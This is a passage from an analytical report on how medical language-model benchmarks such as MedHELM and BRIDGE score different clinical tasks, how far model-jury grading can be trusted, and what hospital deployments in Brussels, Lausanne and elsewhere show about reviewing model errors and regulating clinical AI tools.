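|---|---|---|---|
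| Patient communication and education | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53–0.63 |

All nine models scored higher on note generation and patient communication than on decision support. On BRIDGE, scores are by far the highest for diagnosis and prognosis, and summarisation scores are about half of classification scores.

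The two teams also explain their results in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that classification scores well because its labels are clear and discrete. Bedi and colleagues suggest that writing free text uses models' strengths in natural language, while structured reasoning requires specialist knowledge and logic. Each explanation is plausible for that team's own results but would not easily account for the other's, and neither team tested its explanation.

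Some of MedHELM's categories mix scoring methods. Three of the eight sets in patient communication require a choice from a fixed list, and the jury grades two of the 12 in decision support. Averaging the individual scores by scoring method gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o averages 0.80 on the 13 sets that the jury grades and 0.70 on the other 24. DeepSeek-R1 averages 0.88 and 0.69 on the same two groups.

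MedHELM and BRIDGE also both include a task in which models write a patient's "brief hospital course" from MIMIC-IV records. GPT-4o scored at least 0.74 on this task in MedHELM, but its average across BRIDGE's five summarisation tasks was less than half that.

### How far to trust the jury

To check the jury, Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers by the same criteria. These were 31 visit notes and 25 answers to patients' questions. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none:

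| Agreement with clinicians | All 56 answers | Visit notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The researchers conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians better than clinicians agreed with each other. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence interval for the jury's agreement score of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On visit notes, the jury did worse than ROUGE-L. The comparison also favours the jury, because the researchers compared its ratings with the average of several clinicians' ratings, which is steadier than one clinician's rating and therefore easier to agree with.

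A bigger problem for comparing categories is that the researchers standardised each rater's scores before calculating agreement, which removes any difference in leniency. Suppose clinicians rate three notes 2, 3 and 4, and the jury rates them 4, 4.5 and 5. Standardising makes the two sets identical, so agreement is perfect even though the jury's average is 1.5 points higher. A high coefficient would therefore support using the jury to rank answers, but it wouldn't show whether a jury score of 0.80 is better than an accuracy of 0.70.

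The clarity ratings are a good reason to be suspicious of the jury's scores. The three jurors' average ratings were 3.9 to 4.4 for accuracy, 3.4 to 3.8 for completeness and 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity. Clarity is a third of the score and almost any current model writes clearly, so the jury's scale also has a floor above zero in practice. A summary rated 5 for clarity but 1 for both accuracy and completeness would average 2.33, or 0.33 if the ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. The published scores fit this conversion.

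On the same scale, the jurors' ratings of free text average about 0.81 with all three criteria, 0.73 without clarity and 0.67 for completeness alone. The nine models average 0.68 on the tasks that the jury doesn't grade. Free text's lead of 13 points therefore shrinks to about 5 without clarity, and disappears if only completeness counts. Even then, free text trails by only about 1 point, much less than the 36 points by which GPT-4o's summarisation trails its classification on BRIDGE.

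Three of the nine models also graded their own answers. This could have raised their scores, but it can't explain the order of the categories, because DeepSeek-R1 wasn't on the jury and had the highest free-text average. Bedi and colleagues tried seven juries and usually found similar rankings, though this check wouldn't detect leniency shared by all the jurors.

### Other differences between the benchmarks

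MedHELM's tasks with fixed answers look harder than BRIDGE's. MedHELM's decision support tasks include calculating medical scores from patients' notes, on which the best of the nine models scored 0.35. BRIDGE's diagnosis tasks include choosing among four abdominal conditions, which is much easier. Part of the reversal probably comes from this difference in tasks and would remain even if both benchmarks graded free text the same way.

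The administration category is particularly strong evidence that a short list of permitted answers does not make a task easy. It has the lowest scores, yet four of its five sets of tasks offer only two or three permitted answers, and the fifth involves billing codes. In one of the four, models must decide whether a condition, such as acute kidney injury, was present when the patient arrived. The nine models scored between 0.47 and 0.60, so if "yes" and "no" were equally common, even the best was only slightly better than random guessing.

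The jury also depends less on the reference than ROUGE does, which helps when the reference is faulty. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference summaries of radiology reports included information from elsewhere in the patient's record that the models hadn't received. A good summary would lose ROUGE points for omitting that information. The jury gave similar scores whether or not the reference had this sort of problem, probably because its instructions let it rely on the reference only when needed.

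MedHELM shows that free text can rank first or last in a benchmark, depending on the tasks and how researchers score them, so its results don't prove that writing notes is easier than supporting decisions.

### A fine-tuning study from 2024

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, tested classification, triage and summarisation on the same two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each model on correct answers, then trained it further on pairs of correct and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. Each cell below gives Llama's score first and Mistral's second:

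| Task | Before training | Correct answers | Correct and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection or not, from a description (F1) | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Cause of low blood sodium, from three laboratory values (F1) | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.27, 0.16 |
| Is a patient's message urgent? (F1) | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |
| Should a doctor or an assistant reply? (F1) | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.74, 0.66 |
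| Discharge note in two or three sentences (rating from 1 to 5) | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |

The first four tasks all have two or three labels, but their scores range from 0.16 to 0.98. The sodium task had three equally common diagnoses. If its F1 is the unweighted average across the three, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score 0.17, so the models may have done little more than this. They evidently interpreted the numbers poorly, even with only three diagnoses to choose from.

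Who should reply depends on how a clinic divides its work, which a model can't know in advance. Training on correct and rejected answers raised F1 by 17 to 19 points. A classification task can therefore depend on local conventions as much as an extraction task does.

As in MedHELM, the summaries scored well because a model graded them. Even before training, Llama's summaries had an average rating of 4.11, equivalent to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above its 0.63 for recognising a urinary infection. GPT-4 graded the summaries and also wrote the reference summaries used in training, so some of the improvement after training may be better imitation of GPT-4.

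The study's exam questions are better evidence that a list of answers helps. Savage and colleagues removed the options from diagnosis and treatment questions in MedQA, a collection of licensing-exam questions, and had physicians mark the free-text answers. The untrained models got 7% and 22% right. In MedHELM, three other small models got 46% to 58% right on MedQA questions that included the options.

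If each question had four options, correcting for chance would reduce those scores to between 28% and 43%. They would still be higher than the scores without options, and unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the difference because physicians marked the answers. But the models and the selection of questions also differed, so the size of the benefit from having options is uncertain.

### How much of the gap survives

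There is no good evidence that any of the 36-point gap between classification and summarisation arises because summarisation is harder. Model graders score free text higher than the other tasks, and roughly the same when their generous clarity ratings are removed. Models do make serious omissions in summaries, but we can infer very little about how often from a ROUGE score of 33.5.

More of the gap survives for extraction. The table shows how far GPT-4o's extraction scores fall below its classification score, before and after correcting for chance. The corrected columns treat every classification task as having the same number of equally common labels:

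| | Uncorrected | Two labels | Four labels | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 24 points | 7 points ahead | 14 points | 20 points |
| Event extraction | 40 points | 9 points | 30 points | 37 points |

Strict matching probably explains much of the remaining gap. When a person reread Qwen2.5's apparent errors in dating findings from French reports, roughly half were acceptable. But many of the dates were still wrong, and Guellil and colleagues found much lower scores for detailed extraction using the same metric. My rough guess is that 10 to 20 points of the 40-point gap for event extraction exist because the task is harder, but this estimate combines results from studies with different notes and models.

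### The same facts in four forms

Researchers could measure the gap properly by asking for the same facts from the same notes in different forms. Take the rash in Mrs Adler's ward note:

| Form | Request | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which drug did the rash follow: amoxicillin, doxycycline, ibuprofen or none stated? | Amoxicillin |
| Short answer | Which drug did the rash follow? | The amoxicillin she started first |
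| Extraction | List every finding with its status, timing and cause | Rash: present, after first dose, caused by amoxicillin |
| Summary | Summarise the note for her general practitioner | Any summary that mentions the rash and the right drug |

Two clinicians would read 200 notes and agree on five facts in each that the next reader needs, for a total of 1,000. The researchers would also ask about some things the notes don't mention, to catch invented answers. They would start a new session for every request, so that the options in one form couldn't reveal the answer in another.

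Other clinicians would then judge whether each answer contained the fact and was correct, using the same rule for all four forms. The score for each form would be the share of facts that are right, with the choice form corrected for chance. A few clinicians should also complete all four forms themselves, to show the highest score that is realistic for each.

Suppose the model got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right, after correction for guessing (90% before), and 85% of the short-answer questions. Providing a list of options would add only about two points. If clinicians accepted 80% of the extracted facts but exact matching accepted 55%, strict matching would lower the extraction score by 25 points. If only 70% of the facts appeared correctly in the summaries, the model would be omitting or garbling facts that it could state when asked. Rerunning the summaries with a list of topics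 to cover would show whether it had just lacked instructions.

A thousand facts should be enough to detect fairly small differences. If two forms gave different results for 15% of the facts, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.2 percentage points, or somewhat more because facts from the same note aren't independent.

A version that takes less work could start with existing answers. Bedi and colleagues already calculated ROUGE for the free-text answers that had a reference, so they could publish each category's average ROUGE score alongside its average jury score. Wu and colleagues stored every model's responses, so a jury could grade the summaries without anyone rerunning the 95 models.

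## Where hospitals can rely on language models

On BRIDGE, GPT-4o scores 77 for diagnosis and prognosis and 25 for discharge and administration. A hospital that saw only these two scores might rely on the model for diagnosis but not for discharge work.

Hospitals shouldn't decide where to use language models from benchmark scores alone, because a score doesn't show how much harm an error does, whether anyone catches it or how many patients it reaches. Models can be worth using for some low-scoring work, such as finding facts in a record, if a clinician can quickly check the answer. But clinicians miss many of the errors in model-written drafts, so a hospital has to test its review process as well as the model.

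### From a higher score to more trust

The argument for trusting a model where it scores highest has four premises:

1. The model scores higher at one clinical stage than at another.
2. A higher score means that it makes fewer mistakes there.
3. It will make about as few mistakes on this hospital's own patients.
4. Fewer mistakes mean less harm.

Models score higher on classification than on extraction and summarisation in BRIDGE, but it's doubtful that this makes them more reliable at classification, because BRIDGE scores different types of task with different metrics. For example, GPT-4o's 33.5 for summarisation doesn't mean that two thirds of its summaries are wrong.

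The third premise depends on how closely the test resembles the hospital's own work. BRIDGE's triage and referral tasks, for example, include no emergency triage.

The fourth premise would fail even if the first three were true. A rough formula for the harm a tool does is:

expected harm = n × e × (1 − d) × c

Here *n* is the number of patients the tool is used on, *e* is the share of its outputs that contain an error, *d* is the share of those errors that someone catches in time, and *c* is the average harm from an error that nobody catches. A benchmark score can at best help estimate *e*.

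The other three terms can outweigh the error rate. A tool with a 1% error rate makes 400 errors a year if a hospital uses it for 40,000 discharges, while one with a 10% error rate makes 20 if a specialist clinic uses it for 200 referrals.

### A triage label and a discharge summary

Suppose a hospital uses two tools on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need urgent care. The first labels each arriving patient urgent or non-urgent with a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses 10 of the 100 urgent patients. The second drafts a discharge summary for each patient, and 5% of the drafts, or 50, contain a serious error.

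A nurse sees every patient and corrects half of the missed urgent cases. A doctor reads every summary. Of the 50 serious errors, 20 are false statements and 30 are omissions. The doctor catches 90% of the false statements but only 40% of the omissions, which are harder to notice.

| | Triage label | Discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who could suffer this kind of error | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors before review | 10 | 50 |
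| Errors the reviewer catches | 5 | 18 + 12 = 30 |
| Errors left | 5 | 20 |

The summaries leave four times as many errors, although "5% serious errors" sounds better than "misses 10%". The two percentages have different denominators.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours in the waiting room, while a general practitioner may have weeks to notice that a summary looks odd. If a missed urgent case does four times as much harm on average as an uncaught error in a summary, the two tools are equally harmful when staff check their output. Removing either check changes this, even with the same models. If the department lets the label set the queue without a nurse's check, all 10 misses remain and the triage tool becomes twice as harmful as the summaries. If doctors instead sign the summaries unread, all 50 errors remain and the summaries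 become two and a half times as harmful as the checked triage label.

The hospital also needs to know what would happen without the tools. If nurses working alone would miss eight urgent patients and doctors' own summaries would contain 30 serious errors, both tools are improvements. If nurses alone would miss only three, the triage tool makes things worse, perhaps because a reassuring label makes nurses less suspicious. (Sensitivity also leaves out false alarms.)

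Hospitals can realistically expect serious errors in about 5% of some drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a tool that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. They checked 356 of its 7,545 notes for errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of hospital uses, reports that 18% of the checked notes had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

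### An assistant at a Brussels hospital

Hospital staff don't necessarily use models most for the tasks with the highest benchmark scores. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on the hospital's own server and appears inside the patient record.

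When a doctor asks a question, the software gives the model the patient's allergies, medications and long-term conditions, along with up to 20 documents from the record. It can also fetch letters from other hospitals, local procedures and medical literature. Each answer lists its sources, which the doctor can open without leaving the record.

After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations:

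| Purpose | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 36.8% |
| Summarisation | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% |
| Clinical decision support | 11.0% |
| Other, such as translation | 5.0% |

These shares are approximate, because a model sorted the conversations by their title and first message. But the first three categories make up 84% of the total and resemble the extraction and summarisation tasks on which models score poorly in BRIDGE.

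This use can be reasonable. Low scores for extraction and summarisation are partly due to strict matching and ROUGE, as earlier comparisons showed, and a doctor who asks for last year's kidney results doesn't need the exact span an annotator would have marked. The doctor can also check the number against the source in seconds, which is much harder to do with a predicted risk of death. Reading the record without a model is also slow. Emergency physicians at Saint-Luc spend an average of 20 minutes per patient going through the available information before a consultation.

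Source links are much less useful for catching omissions. If Mrs Adler returned to hospital years later and her rash appeared only in an old ward note outside the 20 documents, the assistant would leave it out of her past reactions, and every link would still support what the answer said. In the pilot, omission was the most common reason users gave for a negative rating. One doctor said the assistant seemed unable to access pathology reports.

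Users reported only one hallucination in the pilot. The assistant wrote that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, which wasn't in the notes but turned out to be true. This low count is weak evidence of safety, because users rated only 5.8% of the answers. After the hospital-wide launch they rated fewer than 1%, giving 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones.

Many staff found the assistant worth returning to, as 561 of the 1,028 users in Griot and colleagues' study kept using it at least weekly. We can't infer from this how often it misled them, and the researchers deliberately did not measure time saved or patient outcomes.

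### How well clinicians catch errors in drafts

The case for using models on tasks where they score low depends heavily on review of their output, and the evidence on review is mixed. In a study reported in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), researchers planted errors in simulated discharge summaries. Cancer specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%.

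Primary care doctors also missed errors in a simulation of replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of them sent at least one model-written reply that still contained a mistake, and that some of the mistakes were serious.

Speech recognition errors seem easier to catch than those of language models. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Reviewers may have caught so many because misheard words often make a sentence look strange, whereas a false sentence from a language model usually reads as smoothly as a true one.

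In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (Small and colleagues, 2025), researchers at NYU Langone compared how much effort it took to edit models' and physicians' summaries of hospital stays. Ten residents revised both kinds of draft under time pressure. According to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the residents changed a smaller share of the models' text, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the edited versions of the models' drafts.

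Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, would explain this result. But the residents were also reading about patients they hadn't treated, and a doctor who had looked after Mrs Adler for four days would be more likely to notice the wrong antibiotic. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its model-written summaries to its source.

Doctors' experience may also affect whether they catch a model's errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, the South Korean study, audited 50 drafts and found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing without the model had left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. Some omissions may therefore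 be facts that doctors don't consider worth including.

Results from live use look better, though they measure review less directly. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that in a small pilot, errors were rare and physician burnout fell significantly, but time savings were modest. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), which appears to describe the same pilot, reports that physicians used the model's text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. The main concern was missing details.

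Doctors may save little time with a language model if they have to check every sentence against the record, so a large time saving may mean they aren't checking. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a tool for rehabilitation discharge summaries that cut the median writing time from 23 minutes to 10. Of 11 summaries sampled for safety, nine had at least one error that a therapist needed to check.

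Hospitals can also have the clinician write and the model check, as in the Nairobi clinics. The oncology results suggest that models could be good at this, but errors that researchers plant may be easier to find than real ones. Clinicians will also soon ignore a model that raises too many false alarms.

### Six small models on seven tasks in Lausanne

A hospital can learn much more from a test on its own records than from a public benchmark. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland and reported it in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*. Rules on patient data kept them from using outside services, and their server had three older graphics cards, so they tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The tests were zero-shot and mostly used French hospital text.

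| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences in a letter | 500 discharge letters | F1 from 76% to 99.8% |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 records | Best macro F1 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | Best macro F1 0.35 |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
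| Summarise letters for clinicians | 40 letters | Best length-adjusted ROUGE 0.169 |
| Rewrite letters for patients | 14 letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability and tone |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | No model reached "satisfied" on any criterion |

In the first task, the researchers hid two invented sentences, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", far apart in half of the letters and asked what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 99.8%. It scored only 0.21 on the side effects of immunotherapy, which doctors describe in many different ways. Both tasks used the same kind of document, in the same language, from the same hospital, so even a local test can mislead if it measures a different task from the one the hospital needs.

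The average scores also leave out useful differences between models. Four of the models scored between 0.33 and 0.34 at finding identifying details. For names alone, Mistral-Small scored 0.84 and the other five models scored zero. One of those five, a medical model, answered "John Doe" for every record. A much smaller model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own labelled documents scored 0.94 overall and 0.95 for names. A hospital that wants to remove patients' names from its records would do better with the trained model than with any of the six.

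Automatic metrics can be misleading for translation. Phi-4 ranked first on similarity of meaning, but clinicians preferred Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Small. They found no hallucinations in Mistral-Small's 20 translations, but found them in 11 translations from the worst model, a medical version of Phi-4.

The summarisation score of 0.169 is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues consider it evidence of poor quality, but no clinicians rated those summaries. If the reference text was the original letter, a 300-word summary of a 1,500-word letter could contain at most a fifth of its words, so 0.169 would be close to the highest possible score.

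The poor results for decision support come from only ten cases, which Xu and colleagues argue is enough to show that a system is unreliable. Ten cases can reveal a serious fault, but ten good results wouldn't show that a model is safe. If a model makes no serious errors in ten cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 59 cases without a serious error, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 299.

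These findings apply to six small models, all now old, that were given no solved examples. Saint-Luc's model is about ten times the size of the largest one in Lausanne and runs on a server that cost $400,000. A newer small model might do much better, but a hospital would have to repeat the test to find out.

### Testing a tool before use

Xu and colleagues recommend defining the task and its likely errors, building a local test set, measuring several aspects of performance, and studying the failures. Their recommendations and the evidence on leaked information and review suggest five steps for a hospital. Suppose Mrs Adler's hospital wants a tool to help its triage nurses.

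1. **Define the task and the clinical stage.** "Help with triage" is too vague to test. "Suggest one of five levels after the nurse's first note" is specific enough, and the hospital can then decide which errors would matter most. For triage, that is probably a Level 1 or 2 patient whom the tool places lower.
2. **Use only the information available at that moment.** The test records should stop at the time of the nurse's decision, before Mrs Adler's X-ray and diagnosis.
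3. **Compare it with current practice.** Nurses should triage some of the same patients with the tool and others without it, and senior staff who don't know which is which should judge the results. The comparison should cover the nurse and tool together, because that is what the hospital would actually use. Past records or simulated patients are safest for this step.
4. **Run it silently.** The tool then processes live patients, but staff don't see its answers. This can expose problems that a tidy test set hides, such as missing documents or slow replies. In the first week of Saint-Luc's pilot, the assistant sometimes failed to retrieve clinical documents.
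5. **Monitor it after launch.** Someone should regularly check a random sample of outputs, because so few users send feedback. If 5% of outputs normally contain a serious error, a sample of 100 will have ten or more only about 3% of the time, so a month with ten would justify an investigation.

The hospital should repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes. At Saint-Luc, staff try a new model on exam questions and internal tasks, then have selected physicians use it before everyone else. The internal tasks and the physicians' trial are probably more informative than the exam questions.

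A silent run can't show how the tool changes nurses' decisions, since they never see it. If the tool could delay urgent care, the hospital should therefore start with a small group of nurses and expand its use only if the results remain good. But better decisions may not lead to measurably better health, as the Nairobi trial found.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act treats some emergency triage tools as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without clinically assessing or diagnosing them. A system that estimates healing time to help manage beds falls outside this triage category.

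These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices.

A triage tool that assesses symptoms may well be a medical device too. If it is high-risk both as a triage tool and as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A public hospital would need legal advice on whether this deadline covers its tools.

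Low-risk uses can also fall under medical device law. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as an in-house medical device, though staff mostly use it to find information and write notes.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in final form in January 2026. It explains which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the guidance replaces the 2022 version and interprets four criteria from a 2016 law. One criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, so a tool that reads X-rays can't use the exemption.

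Under another criterion, described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient. A treatment suggestion with links to the relevant notes and guidelines would fit this criterion better than an unexplained triage level. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, which is a further difficulty for emergency triage.

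Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, so hospitals and suppliers have to work out how it applies to language models. The review criterion also concerns whether the software is designed to let clinicians check its recommendations, but clinicians who can check them may still miss mistakes. A hospital could measure how often clinicians miss them by planting errors in test drafts, as the oncology researchers did.
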